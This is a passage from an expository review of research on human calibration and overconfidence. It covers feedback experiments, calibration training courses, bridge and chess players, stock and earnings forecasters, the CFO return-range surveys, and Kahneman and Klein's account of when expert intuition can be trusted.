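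A second experiment, with 388 people in its analysis, varied how often participants received feedback. Two rounds of feedback reduced bias about as much as ten. Overconfidence was about 4 points lower with feedback than without. Random error increased again for people who saw the individual figure after every forecast. Groups that received a summary of how far their inflation forecasts had been from the truth were more overconfident than groups that saw individual outcomes. The summaries did not compare participants' confidence with how often they had been right, so they were not calibration feedback.

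Outcomes reduced overconfidence about inflation but not about jurors, perhaps partly because the overconfidence about inflation was larger. Only about a quarter of the inflation forecasts fell within 20% of the truth, although participants without feedback put the chance of this at 58% on average. After ten forecasts, someone who expected five or six successes would typically have had two or three. If the true success rate had been 58%, three or fewer successes would have occurred only about 7% of the time. People judging jurors were overconfident by a much smaller margin, which is harder to notice without a tally.

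People used probabilities badly even with feedback. Their average Brier score was 0.29, compared with 0.35 without feedback. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and saying 25% every time would have scored about 0.19. Two or three rounds of feedback persuaded participants that they had been too confident, but they did not lower their confidence nearly enough.

### Changing the numbers or judging better

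People can become better calibrated just by relabelling their confidence, for example by saying 75% wherever they would once have said 90%. They still sort cases exactly as before, so relabelling, like a statistical correction, can improve reliability but not resolution. Improving resolution usually requires learning more about the task.

Relabelling works only while the cases stay about as difficult as those in training. Suppose someone is right 65% of the time on a hard test but claims 80% on average. After seeing these results, they subtract 15 points from every probability, which makes their average correct. They then take an easier test, on which they are right 85% of the time and would have claimed 85% before the adjustment. If they still subtract 15 points, they will claim 70% and be 15 points underconfident.

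Stone and Opel's experiment with slides of artworks shows relabelling in unusual detail. Of the students, 29 saw their own calibration graphs, 30 heard the lecture and 25 got neither. Overconfidence on the hard slides fell by 8 points among the students who saw their graphs and by 2 in the control group. After training, those who had seen their graphs rarely used 0% or 100%, and most of their probabilities lay between 30% and 70%. In the other two groups, 0% and 100% were the most common answers and generally the worst calibrated. At a given stated probability, the students who had seen their graphs were only slightly better calibrated than the others, so they became less overconfident mostly by avoiding the extreme numbers.

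The lecture improved the Brier score more than the graphs did. On the hard slides, the average score improved by 0.054 among the students who heard the lecture, 0.039 among those who saw their graphs and 0.013 in the control group. Only the lecture group's improvement was significantly larger than the control group's. Someone who wanted the best probabilities would therefore have done well to choose the students who heard the lecture, although they were the most overconfident.

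Stone and Opel suggest that the lecture raised overconfidence because it presented the features of each period as firm rules, so students expected to recognize nearly everything. In an earlier study by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, people examined samples of European and American handwriting and had to work out any rules for themselves. They identified 71% of new samples correctly, compared with 51% for people without this training, and were less overconfident. Knowledge of a task can therefore raise or lower overconfidence, depending on whether confidence or accuracy rises faster.

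### Researchers take their own test

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also tested people who knew about overconfidence. In *How well do probability experts assess probabilities?* (1980), they compared 8 researchers and assistants who had studied probability judgments (including themselves), 15 people who had been trained in their experiments three months to a year earlier, and 12 untrained people. Everyone answered 500 questions about populations, distances and historical dates.

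| | Untrained | Trained | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 68% | 67% | 75% |
| Overconfidence (percentage points) | 6 | −3 | −7 |
| Miscalibration (reliability term) | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.010 |
| Share of answers given 100% | 22% | 10% | 8% |
| Sensitivity to difficulty | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

All eight researchers had overcorrected and were underconfident. As a group, they were no better calibrated than people who had never heard of calibration. The trained group was the best calibrated. When its members said they were 100% certain, they were right 96% of the time, compared with 85% for the untrained group.

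But the training seems to have lowered people's confidence without making them better at recognizing hard questions. The last row of the table compares the harder half of the questions with the easier half, dividing the increase in average confidence by the increase in accuracy. A person whose confidence fully reflects the difference in difficulty scores 1. The trained people scored no better than the untrained ones.

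Lichtenstein and Fischhoff therefore suggested that the trained group might have been lucky that the new test was about as hard for them as their last training session. They answered 67% of the questions correctly on both. On a much easier test, they would probably have been underconfident. The researchers' analysis suggested that untrained people would be best calibrated on a test where they got about 78% of the answers right, and trained people on one where they got about 63% right.

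The researchers were significantly more sensitive to difficulty than the other two groups, which is the only evidence here of better discrimination. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's measurements contradict *The Psychology of Confidence*, which later described the researchers as no more sensitive than untrained people. Years of studying the subject may have helped them, or people who are good at judging difficulty may be more likely to study confidence. The researchers also knew more of the answers. Neither Lichtenstein nor Fischhoff could explain how the researchers had done it.

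Niu and Harvey's results fit the same pattern. Feedback reduced overconfidence about easy and difficult inflation forecasts by about the same amount. People learned that forecasting inflation was harder than they had thought, but not which countries' inflation was hardest to forecast.

### Commercial courses and an app

Companies now sell calibration training. Kelly and Mandel tested one such course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*. The online course takes three or four hours and includes six calibration tests with feedback. It also teaches people to check their confidence with an imaginary bet. A person who is 80% sure of an answer imagines choosing between $1,000 if the answer is right and $1,000 if a wheel with an 80% chance of winning comes up. Someone who prefers the wheel should lower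 their estimate.

Before and after the course, the analysts judged 20 true-or-false statements about city populations and gave 20 ranges, each of which they were 90% sure contained a particular city's population. At first they were overconfident about the ranges and underconfident about the statements. After the course, their ranges were much better calibrated, but they had become even more underconfident about the statements. Analysts who improved more on one task did not tend to improve more on the other.

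The course appeared to work very well when judged only by the ranges, but to do harm when judged only by the statements. Kelly and Mandel think it mainly taught analysts to be less confident. It gave much more attention to overconfidence than to underconfidence, and it told people to start with very wide ranges and to imagine that their answers were wrong. The study had no control group, so practice could have contributed, but practice alone does not obviously explain why analysts became more cautious on a task where they were already too cautious.

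Relabelling can still help someone who faces the same kind of case every day, at about the same level of difficulty, because changing the numbers can correct a steady error. The Dutch forecasters at Zierikzee may have done this. But for people who move between easy and hard tasks, a fixed correction may do as much harm as good. In 1982, Lichtenstein herself wrote with Kadane that efforts to train people to be calibrated might be misplaced.

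More recently, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice tested a much shorter programme in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*. In a forecasting tournament, 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than 30 minutes of the app's more challenging training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration and Brier scores. The researchers compared students who were similar in other measured respects, but this method cannot account for unmeasured differences. They describe the result as a proof of concept.

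The benefits of the app's generic training seem to have carried over to football without any instruction about the game, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to train forecasters cheaply. However, relabelling could produce the same result, because students who learned to lower their probabilities would do better at any task on which they had been overconfident. A stronger test would include games with an obvious favourite, where students might begin underconfident and need to raise their probabilities.

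## Bridge players and the role of similar cases, from 1987

Bridge players judge the same kind of event thousands of times and learn each result within minutes. Unlike weather forecasters, they have no employer who scores their probability estimates, so they help show what repetition and prompt feedback can achieve without a written record.

Bridge is a card game for two pairs of players. Each player holds 13 cards that the others cannot see. The pairs first compete in an auction to name a contract, a promise to win at least a certain number of the 13 rounds, or tricks. One member of the pair that wins the auction, the declarer, then plays both of that pair's hands while the partner, the dummy, sits out. The other pair, the defenders, try to defeat the contract.

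Good bidding depends on the chance that a contract will succeed. Under the basic scoring, a pair that promises ten tricks with spades as trumps typically scores 420 points for winning ten and loses 50 for winning nine. If the pair promises only nine tricks, it scores 170 for winning ten and 140 for winning nine. Suppose nine tricks are certain and the chance of a tenth is p. The higher contract is better on average when

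420p − 50(1 − p) > 170p + 140(1 − p)

p > 43%

Defenders can double a contract to raise the stakes, so they face a similar choice. If the ten-trick contract will either succeed or fail by one trick, doubling gains them 50 points when it fails and loses them 170 when it succeeds. They should double only if they are at least 77% sure that it will fail. But Krawczyk and Wilamowski (2022) note in *Calibration and incentives* that players rarely make such forecasts explicitly and never say them aloud before the play ends.

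### Keren's experts and amateurs

In *Facing Uncertainty in the Game of Bridge*, the psychologist Gideon Keren (1987) asked players to write down, after each auction, the probability that the declarer would make the contract. The experts were well calibrated, but the amateurs were overconfident.

Keren argued that feedback helps when the cases are related. A player who has bid ten tricks on many similar hands, and failed on most of them, has learned something about the next such hand. General-knowledge questions are seldom related in this way. Someone who finds out they were wrong about the capital of Brazil is no better able to judge whether they know the longest river in Europe.

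In Keren's account, a calibrated judge needs both a good model of the case and practice at expressing confidence in numbers. Strong bridge players have some of both. They know, for example, that when the opponents hold five cards of a suit, those cards split three and two about 68% of the time. If a contract depends on both that split and one particular opponent holding a missing king, its chance of making is about 34%. An amateur who notices the first requirement but overlooks the second may estimate 68%.

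This explains why meteorologists were no better calibrated than students on general-knowledge questions, despite years of stating probabilities for rain. They had practised using numbers, but their model of the atmosphere was no help with questions about rivers and capitals. The physicians who overestimated the probability of pneumonia may have had a fair model of the disease but little practice with numbers.

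However, participants in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's 1980 training experiments became better calibrated on unrelated general-knowledge questions after seeing summaries of their own records. A person's habitual overconfidence will show up in such a summary even when the questions have nothing in common. Keren's condition therefore seems to matter more for learning from individual outcomes than for learning from a calibration curve.

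### Why the amateurs did not learn

Keren's amateurs were overconfident even though they also had long experience of related cases and saw their results at once. A player who enters one 27-deal tournament a week sees about 1,400 contracts a year, which is more than enough for anyone who keeps a tally to detect an average error of, say, 10 percentage points.

Some later writers do not address this difficulty. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* cites Keren's study, along with Murphy and Winkler's work on weather forecasters, as evidence that a lot of practice with immediate and unambiguous feedback can reduce overconfidence. The experts' results fit that claim, but the amateurs' results show that such practice is not enough. Keren also did not vary the feedback, so his study cannot show that feedback caused the experts' good calibration.

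The amateurs may never have made a forecast that the outcome could correct. A player can choose a contract by counting points for aces, kings and other high cards, without asking how often it will succeed. If the contract fails, the player may blame an unlucky split or a partner's mistake. An expert who had put the chance of success at 60% can compare that estimate with the result, even if only in memory.

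The amateurs may also have grouped their cases too broadly. Suppose ten-trick contracts succeed 75% of the time when the pair has nine trumps and 45% when it has seven. A player who remembers only that such contracts usually succeed will be overconfident when the pair has seven trumps. An expert who keeps the two groups apart can learn both rates from the same results. Whether cases are related in Keren's sense therefore depends partly on the player, who has to recognize which earlier hands resemble the current one.

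### Better players or more play

Selection could produce the same difference without any learning from feedback. A player who believes a ten-trick contract has a 43% chance, when the true figure is 32%, loses about 50 points on average by bidding it instead of stopping at nine. Players who often overestimate their chances in this way will lose and are unlikely to become experts. Those who do become experts may have judged probabilities well from the start.

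Experts may also be better calibrated because they presumably play more than amateurs. Linnet, Gebauer and colleagues (2010) found that experienced poker players overestimated their chances on the gambles they accepted, but by significantly less than inexperienced players. That comparison cannot separate the effect of practice from that of selection, because people who misjudge their chances at poker lose money and have good reason to quit.

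Park and Santos-Pinto (2010), in *Overconfidence in Tournaments*, asked entrants in a chess tournament in Sintra, Portugal, what percentage of the field would finish below them. Chess players have Elo ratings, which rise and fall with their results against other rated players, so the researchers could measure skill separately from experience. Among 49 players, an extra 100 rating points was associated with forecasts about 3 percentiles closer to the actual result. Players who had entered more tournaments made slightly larger errors, although this could be due to chance.

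This is evidence that accurate forecasts are associated with skill and not simply with time spent playing. But the players were forecasting their own rank, which is a different task from judging a bridge contract, and the strongest players' results may have been easier to predict. The evidence also doesn't show how they became skilled. *Not All Practice Is Created Equal* (2026), an analysis of more than 40,000 chess players, describes a continuing dispute between scholars who think the influence of deliberate practice has been overstated and others who reply that these critics fail to separate it from less effective training.

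That distinction could matter for bridge, because two people might play the same number of deals while only one reviews the failed contracts and works out what the chances had been. Researchers could test for selection by measuring beginners' calibration and following them for years. If future experts were already well calibrated as beginners, feedback would explain less of their calibration as experts.

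### Paying amateurs in Warsaw

Krawczyk and Wilamowski tested whether the amateurs could have given better probabilities if they had tried harder. They repeated Keren's task at four amateur tournaments in Warsaw in 2019, with 190 players who made 2,318 forecasts. At two tournaments, three randomly chosen participants each received 100 zloty (about €23). At the other two, three participants received up to 200 zloty each, depending on their Brier scores.

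The players were poorly calibrated and, like Keren's amateurs, overconfident. Their average probability was 69%, and the researchers' regression results imply that this was about 8 points too high. The calibration curve was much flatter than the diagonal. Contracts that players considered certain or almost certain succeeded only about 75% of the time, while those they considered impossible or very unlikely succeeded about 40% of the time. The 40% figure is less reliable because players probably gave few low probabilities.

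Paying players for accuracy made no significant difference. Krawczyk and Wilamowski suggest that poor calibration reflects intellectual limits more than a lack of motivation, but they acknowledge that the payments may have been too small. About 40 players took part in each tournament that paid for accuracy, and each had roughly a 1 in 13 chance of a prize. If the prize fell in proportion to the Brier score, improving that score from 0.25 to 0.20 would have raised a player's expected winnings by less than one zloty.

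The result is also less decisive because the researchers compared average error and average absolute error between the tournaments, not Brier scores. Absolute error rewards exaggerated confidence, so it could have risen if payment had persuaded players to give up unjustified certainty. Absolute error was 1.6 points higher at the tournaments that paid for accuracy, and average overestimation was 2.4 points lower, but both differences were well within the range of chance.

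A second, more informative part of the experiment compared players' confidence by role. The declarer and the dummy both want the contract to succeed, but only the declarer can affect the play. If wishful thinking causes overestimates, the declarer and dummy should both be more confident than the defenders. If people overrate their own play, only the declarer should be. The researchers found no significant difference between the roles.

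Even the defenders overestimated the declarer's chances, although they wanted the contract to fail. Neither hope nor pride explains that error. The amateurs may have taken the auction too readily as proof that the winning pair had the cards it needed, which would be a flaw in their understanding of the game. Krawczyk and Wilamowski suggest that players may instead hedge against disappointment. A declarer would avoid calling a contract very likely to succeed for fear of then losing it, and defenders would do the reverse. Such hedging could hide a real difference between the roles.

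The chance of holding the best cards can also be easier to judge than the chance of making a contract. In *Probability estimation in poker*, Liley and Rakow (2010) asked 69 moderately experienced players to estimate the chance that they would end a hand with the best cards at the table. Their judgments were generally accurate. For more than five-sixths of the players, the correlation between judged and true probabilities was above 0.8, and the average judgment for each hand correlated with the true probability at 0.96. A high correlation does not guarantee calibration, but the players overestimated their chances only slightly, mainly when the true chance was below 70%.

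The players' remaining errors came from giving slightly too much weight to their own two cards and too little to the number of opponents who might hold something better. The poker task depended only on the cards, while a bridge contract also depends on how well three people play them. Liley and Rakow also compared each judgment with a true probability instead of a single win or loss, so luck in the outcomes could not distort their results.

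### Predicting one's own results

Bridge players have been much worse at predicting their own results. Simons (2013), in *Unskilled and optimistic*, followed competitive players at a local club for two months. The club played duplicate bridge, in which different tables play the same cards and each pair is scored relative to the others. Players predicted their result before each session and learned afterwards how accurate they had been.

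The players' predictions were too high, and the weaker players overestimated the most. Psychologists call this pattern the Dunning–Kruger effect. The usual explanation is that people who lack a skill also lack the knowledge to notice that they lack it. But these players knew how good they were compared with the rest of the club, and their memories of past results were unbiased. They seem to have known their usual level and expected to do better this time. They kept overestimating even though they received accurate feedback on their predictions after every session.

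Part of the difference between weak and strong players may be statistical. If everyone predicts something close to an average score, the weakest players will overestimate their results and the strongest will underestimate theirs. This effect cannot explain why predictions were too high overall.

Chess players show the same optimism on a much larger scale. Heck, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*, surveyed 3,388 rated tournament players, who had an average of 18.8 years of tournament experience. On average, they put their true ability 89 Elo points above their rating. The Elo formula gives a player who is d points stronger than an opponent an expected score of

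1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

which for 89 points is about 0.63, where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. Players with average ratings predicted that they would win six out of ten games against someone with the same rating, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don’t Dent Positive Self-Assessments*. About 60% of players thought their rating was too low, four times as many as thought it was too high.

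Some of the overconfident players had a reasonable excuse, because a rating is based on past games and lags behind the ability of someone who is improving quickly. But a year later, only 11.3% of the overconfident group had reached the rating they claimed to deserve. The lowest-rated players overestimated themselves the most, and the top-rated players were calibrated. In APS Observer's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?*, the psychologist David Dunning repeats the explanation that people without expertise cannot recognize what they lack. That explanation fits badly here, because even weak players can see from their published ratings how weak they are.

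The Sintra players overestimated their finishing position by 7 percentiles on average, even though their estimates of how many entrants had lower ratings than theirs were close to the truth, with a correlation of 0.87. Park and Santos-Pinto found that the players' forecasts would have been more accurate if they had given more weight to those estimates. But only 60 of the 93 entrants gave a forecast, and the more modest players may have stayed out of the survey.

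Evidence from the two Californian poker tournaments in the same survey is weaker than it looks. Players overestimated their finishing position by 10 percentiles in one and 7 in the other, and their forecasts had almost no relation to where they finished. But the researchers paid only for forecasts within four or five percentiles of the truth. A player who thought luck would decide everything could give an optimistic forecast, such as the 80th percentile, and have about the same chance of winning the money as with a forecast of the 50th.

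*Do pokers players know how good they are?* (MacKay, Bard and colleagues, 2014) provides more direct evidence on poker. In the study, 278 gamblers played against a computer program that could estimate their skill. Those who gambled online rated their own ability higher than offline players did, but played no better.

### Events and oneself

These results suggest that someone can learn to judge a recurring event without learning to judge their own standing. The two overlap in bridge, because a declarer's own play helps decide whether a contract succeeds. Even so, a personal stake in an outcome evidently does not always ruin a forecast. Keren's experts gave good probabilities even though some were for their own contracts, and the declarers in Warsaw were not significantly more biased than anyone else.

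The consequences of being wrong may matter more. A player who overestimates contracts bids too high and loses points, but one who expects a better session than usual, or believes their rating is unfair, can go on thinking so for years without losing points for it. The experts also judged contracts as part of playing well, while the club players predicted their session results only because a researcher asked. This explanation fits the evidence from bridge and chess, but the studies did not test it.

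Self-prediction does improve in some settings. *The unskilled-and-unaware problem and performance feedback*, a study of keyboard typing, found that many people overestimated their performance without feedback. Feedback greatly improved their predictions, and information about other people's results helped as much as information about their own. Typing speed is fairly steady and does not depend on an opponent, so typists who learn their usual speed have little reason to expect an unusually good result. A bridge player's results vary from one session to the next, so the player can more easily hope for an unusually good one.

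The comparison between forecasting events and forecasting one's own results still relies on different people doing different tasks. Keren's experts forecast contracts, while the members of Simons's club forecast their session results and may have been weaker players. In a direct test, the same players would make both kinds of forecast over one season. If experts who were calibrated about contracts still overestimated their session results, neither their skill nor their familiarity with probabilities could explain the difference.

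## Stock pickers and unpredictable environments, from 1991

Investors get prompt and clear feedback, because a listed share has a published price every trading day and a small investor's opinion doesn't affect it. Yet people who forecast share prices have been poor at stating probabilities. The usual explanation, that share prices are unpredictable, accounts for forecasters' inability to tell which shares will rise and which will fall, but not for their overconfidence.

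### Worse than a flat guess

Yates, McDaniel and Brown (1991), in *Probabilistic Forecasts of Stock Prices and Earnings*, checked a surprising Swedish result. In 1972 Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein had reported an experiment with 72 people, including bankers, stock market experts, statisticians, and business teachers and students. Every two weeks for 20 weeks, they assigned probabilities to five possible ranges for the price change of each of 12 shares, and saw their scores to date. Only three of the 72 did better on average than someone who gave every range a 20% probability. The feedback produced almost no improvement. The statisticians did best and the bankers did worst.

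Two weeks is a short horizon, so Yates and colleagues tested forecasts over a whole quarter. They recruited 31 finance students at the University of Michigan, 14 undergraduates and 17 graduates, and gave them information on 31 randomly chosen companies. For each company, the students assigned probabilities to six ranges of price change in the first quarter of 1986, from a fall of more than 10% to a rise of more than 10%, and did the same for earnings. They had ten days, could consult anyone except each other, and competed for small cash prizes under a proper scoring rule.

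The rule was Brier's original score, here added up over all six ranges. Someone who gives each range a one-in-six chance always scores

(5/6)² + 5 × (1/6)² = 0.83

| Forecaster | Score for prices | Score for earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates (median) | 1.15 | 1.10 |
| Graduates (median) | 1.20 | 1.25 |
| One-sixth for every range | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Frequencies from past quarters | 0.73 | 0.78 |
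| Frequencies in the quarter itself | 0.58 | 0.76 |

The students would have done much better by copying the frequencies in the last row onto every form. Nobody could have known those frequencies beforehand, but the students had the past prices in their folders.

The graduates did worse than the undergraduates, although they had taken more finance courses and more of them had worked in finance. The two groups were about equally well calibrated: their average probability for each range was about equally far from how often prices fell in that range. Neither group could tell which shares would do better than others, but the graduates varied their probabilities more from one share to the next, in ways unrelated to what the shares did. Yates and colleagues thought the graduates had most likely learned to rely on signs that did not predict prices, though they could not rule out that the signs were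 good and the graduates misused them.

A simpler case shows how such variation worsens a forecaster's score. Suppose every share is equally likely to rise or fall. Someone who always says 50% has a Brier score of 0.25 on the modern scale. Someone who relies on clues unrelated to prices, and says 70% for half the shares and 30% for the rest, scores 0.29. The extra 0.04 is all miscalibration, in this case overconfidence, because only half of the shares given a 70% chance will rise.

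The experiment covered an unusual quarter. About 61% of the shares rose by more than 10%, compared with 28% in the past quarters that the students could look up, so a sensible analyst who said 28% every time would have been 33 points too low. Shares also tend to rise and fall together, so 31 shares in one quarter provide much less evidence than 31 independent tests. But someone who quoted the past frequencies still easily beat the typical student in the same quarter.

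In *The effects of experience and a decision aid on the slope, scatter*, business students and experienced financial analysts assigned probabilities to ranges of earnings for 16 firms. Their forecasts were also less accurate than a flat forecast, which treats every range as equally likely.

### Four weeks in Istanbul

Staël von Holstein had given people only overall scores. Onkal and Muradoglu tried more detailed feedback in late 1991, when 68 Turkish business students forecast the weekly price changes of 34 shares on the Istanbul stock exchange. All of them saw the latest prices before each round, and 19 received no other feedback. Another 24 also saw each price change marked beside their own probabilities. The remaining 25 received all this plus performance feedback: an overall score, a calibration score, and a comparison of their average probability for each range with the actual frequency.

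The table gives each group's median calibration error, the sum of the squared gaps between average probability and frequency. Lower is better.

| Feedback | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices only | 0.061 | 0.369 | 0.106 | 0.035 |
| Outcomes beside own forecasts | 0.088 | 0.373 | 0.076 | 0.030 |
| Performance feedback | 0.078 | 0.365 | 0.089 | 0.029 |
| (One-sixth for every range) | 0.079 | 0.127 | 0.108 | 0.057 |

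Onkal and Muradoglu concluded that feedback of any kind improves calibration, but the bottom row casts doubt on that for the group that saw only prices. The flat forecast in that row never changed, yet its error fell by 0.022 between the first week and the last because the price changes happened to be spread more evenly across the ranges. The error of the prices-only group fell by 0.026. The other two groups improved by more than twice as much as the flat forecast, but the market could strongly affect these figures. In the second week, every group's error at least quadrupled, then fell again.

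The overall scores are better evidence for performance feedback. In the last week, the students who received it had a median score of 0.82, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the other groups. The proportion of them who beat the flat forecast had risen from 12% to 56%. They had also become slightly better at telling which shares would land in which range, a skill known as resolution, which calibration feedback did not improve in Benson and Önkal's football experiment. There may have been more to learn in Istanbul, because the exchange was only five years old and earlier research had found patterns in its prices that a careful investor could exploit. Still, the evidence for the students' advantage comes from a single week of trading.

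### Professionals and amateurs

In 2004 the Swedish researchers Gustaf Törngren and Henry Montgomery compared stock market professionals with psychology students. Participants chose which of two well-known shares would do better over the next month and stated how sure they were. The students were right about half the time and the professionals about 40% of the time. Yet on average the professionals said they were about two-thirds sure, and the students said they were a little under 60% sure.

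A professional who gave 67% confidence every time and was right 40% of the time would have a Brier score of about 0.31, worse than the 0.25 for someone who guessed at random and gave 50% confidence. This does not show that professional training makes people worse than chance, because professionals read much the same news, and one popular idea that failed that month could have lowered the whole group's results. The evidence for their overconfidence is stronger, because they would have been overconfident even if they had been right half the time.

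In *The contested significance of financial expertise in predicting short- and long-term risk*, Jansson twice asked professionals, private shareholders and students to predict the return and risk of stock indices over three months and two years. The professionals generally predicted returns no better than the others, but people with more financial expertise predicted risk more accurately. Markets may offer better clues to risk than to returns, since a turbulent month is often followed by another, whether prices rise or fall.

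The form of the question also affects how overconfident professionals appear. *On the Trend Recognition and Forecasting Ability of Professional Traders* reports an experiment in which students and traders at a large bank judged price trends. They were underconfident when they stated probabilities and overconfident when they gave ranges. The Canadian intelligence analysts whom Kelly and Mandel tested on city populations showed the same contrast. Investors may therefore look more overconfident in a survey that uses only ranges than in one that uses probabilities.

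### The finance chiefs' ranges

In the largest survey of this kind, researchers at Duke University have asked the finance chiefs of American companies every quarter since 2001 to forecast the coming year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The finance chiefs also give a low figure that they think the return has a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high figure that they think it has a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. If they are well calibrated, 80% of returns should fall between the two.

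In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey analysed 13,346 forecasts of stock market returns that finance chiefs made between 2001 and 2011. The actual return fell inside the forecast range only 36.3% of the time, and only 59% of the time even in the calmest quarters. Those who gave narrow ranges for the market also tended to give narrow ranges for the returns on their own companies' projects.

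Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, extended the surveys to 2017. The success rate was 24.0% in the new surveys and 31.5% over the whole period. The finance chiefs' central forecasts averaged about 5.0%, which matched the actual market return. But their ranges were too narrow, averaging 14.3 percentage points wide, while the middle 80% of annual returns since 1950 spanned 40.6 points.

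The width of the range is enough to explain the poor success rate. Annual returns over the period had a standard deviation of 17.1 points. If returns follow a bell curve, about 32% of them will fall within 7.15 points of the average, which is almost exactly the rate that Boutros and colleagues found.

The success rates depend on fewer outcomes than the number of forecasts suggests. Everyone who answered in the same quarter was forecasting the same return, and forecasts made in successive quarters covered overlapping years, so the first 40 surveys cover only about ten separate years. One crash could make hundreds of forecasts wrong, as in early 2008, when all 280 finance chiefs missed. A single crash has less effect on the comparison of widths, which uses returns since 1950. The response rate was also low, usually 5% to 8% of those invited.

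Because many finance chiefs answered repeatedly, Boutros and colleagues could see whether they learned from their mistakes. After a miss, the finance chiefs widened their next range by an average of 2.0 points, from 12.3 points. They widened it by 3.0 points after a first miss but hardly at all after a ninth. The quarter who were worst calibrated at the start widened their ranges by only 3% after a miss, while the best calibrated quarter widened theirs by 24%.

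At that rate, finance chiefs would never learn to make their ranges wide enough. Suppose one starts with a range 12.3 points wide and widens it by 3.0 points after the first miss, then by steadily smaller amounts that reach zero after the ninth. The increases total 13.5 points, so the range ends up about 26 points wide, well short of 40.6.

Boutros and colleagues show that a perfectly consistent learner could behave in this way. Someone who begins almost certain that the market is calm will treat a volatile year as a fluke and change their mind only slightly, so outcomes correct their overconfidence slowly. But the finance chiefs did not have to learn from their own forecasts alone, because they could have looked up how widely the S&P 500's annual returns had varied in the past.

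### Two psychologists who expected to disagree

Stockbrokers have a poor reputation in research on expertise as well. In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau compared occupations in which experienced people judged well with others in which they judged badly. Kahneman and Klein give his lists:

| Experts performed well | Experts performed poorly |
|---|---|
| Livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors | Stockbrokers |
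| Astronomers, physicists, mathematicians | Clinical psychologists, psychiatrists |
| Test pilots, chess masters | Court judges |
| Accountants, insurance analysts | College admissions officers, personnel selectors |
| Photo interpreters | Intelligence analysts |

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Shanteau looked for features of the work that separated the two groups. Experts did better when outcomes were predictable, when they had a lot of experience and good feedback, and when the thing they judged stayed the same during the assessment, as a cow does but a company does not. He also linked better performance to tasks that repeat, concern things rather than people's behaviour, can be broken into parts, and commonly have decision aids.

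Stockbroking has several of these advantages. Brokers make the same kind of judgment repeatedly, see the results, and have plenty of computer programs to help them. But the stocks they judge are unpredictable and keep changing. Brokers' place on the list suggests that repetition and feedback cannot make up for a lack of predictability, at least for accuracy. Shanteau compared how well experts performed, not whether they knew how well they performed.

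Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein came to the same subject from opposite directions. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless. Kahneman understood and believed this feedback, but his confidence did not change, and the next candidate seemed just as easy to read. He called this the illusion of validity.

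Klein had studied fire crew commanders, who had to act too quickly to compare options and usually thought of only one. They imagined how it would work, and changed it or moved on to another if they saw a problem. The first option was usually good, because years of fighting fires had taught them to recognize the situation. Researchers in Klein's tradition also found nurses who could tell that a premature baby had an infection before blood tests showed it. The nurses could not at first explain how they knew, but careful interviews revealed the signs they were using, some of which had not yet appeared in medical textbooks.

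Kahneman and Klein spent several years trying to identify where they disagreed, and found that they differed mostly in temperament. Kahneman enjoyed seeing overconfident experts exposed, while Klein enjoyed seeing experts outperform formulas. They agreed that intuition is recognition, and that an expert can acquire it only under two conditions. The environment must have enough validity, meaning that the available cues predict what will happen. The expert must also be able to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback.

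An environment can have high validity in their sense even when outcomes are uncertain. Poker does, because a skilled player can reliably identify good bets even though many of them lose. They consider the prices of individual shares to have close to zero validity. If public information could show that a share was about to rise, traders would already have bought it and pushed up its price.

They also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Confidence tends to come from how well the information fits together, and weak evidence can fit together perfectly. The environment and the expert's chance to learn it are a better guide to whether a judgment can be trusted.

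Kahneman and Klein think most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, which they call fractionated expertise. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices and bad at spotting fraud. Klein was most interested in experts who meet an unfamiliar case of their usual task, such as a physician whose patient has symptoms that fit no known pattern. Kahneman was more interested in people who use real knowledge to make judgments it doesn't support. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will prosper but still not know whether its shares are cheap, because other investors may have reached the same view and already bought them.

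This second kind of case could produce a lot of overconfidence. Suppose an analyst predicts that a company's sales will grow, and they do. The analyst has learned, correctly, that they understand the company. If they then feel equally sure that the share price will rise, they can't tell from their record on sales whether that confidence is justified. Jansson's finding that expertise helps with risk but not with returns shows a similar division. The Michigan students fit this idea less neatly. They were much better calibrated on earnings than on prices, as it would suggest, but even their earnings forecasts were worse than a flat guess.

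### Calibrated without knowing anything

Investors could be calibrated even though share prices are almost impossible to predict, so unpredictability alone does not explain their miscalibration. If nobody can tell which of two shares will do better, an investor can be calibrated by saying 50%, as with a coin toss. An investor who wants a range for the stock market's return can use the range of past returns. Neither investor needs any skill, only a reasonably stable base rate and the willingness to state it.

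Several theorems establish the same result more generally. In Kadane and Lichtenstein's theorem, an ideal judge has consistent probabilities and learns every outcome in turn. Because the judge has already used everything in the record so far, he or she has no reason to expect the next error to go one way rather than the other, and expects the errors to cancel out in the long run. This holds however well or poorly the judge can predict.

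The Michigan students did not have that kind of feedback, because they forecast all 31 shares at once, before the quarter's results were known. They were like the judge who cannot see how a bent coin lands, because share prices do not change independently and a boom lifts most of them together. Even an ideal judge should therefore have expected their probabilities to differ from the observed frequencies in a single quarter, perhaps by a wide margin. That excuses part of the students' calibration error, but not their habit of varying the probabilities for no good reason.

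In *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985), the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld objected that such theorems make long-run calibration useless for choosing between opinions. Suppose one investor thinks that shares with rising profits will do well, and another thinks that such shares are overpriced. If both are consistent and both get feedback, each is practically certain of being calibrated in the long run, so their certainty gives an outsider no reason to prefer one to the other.

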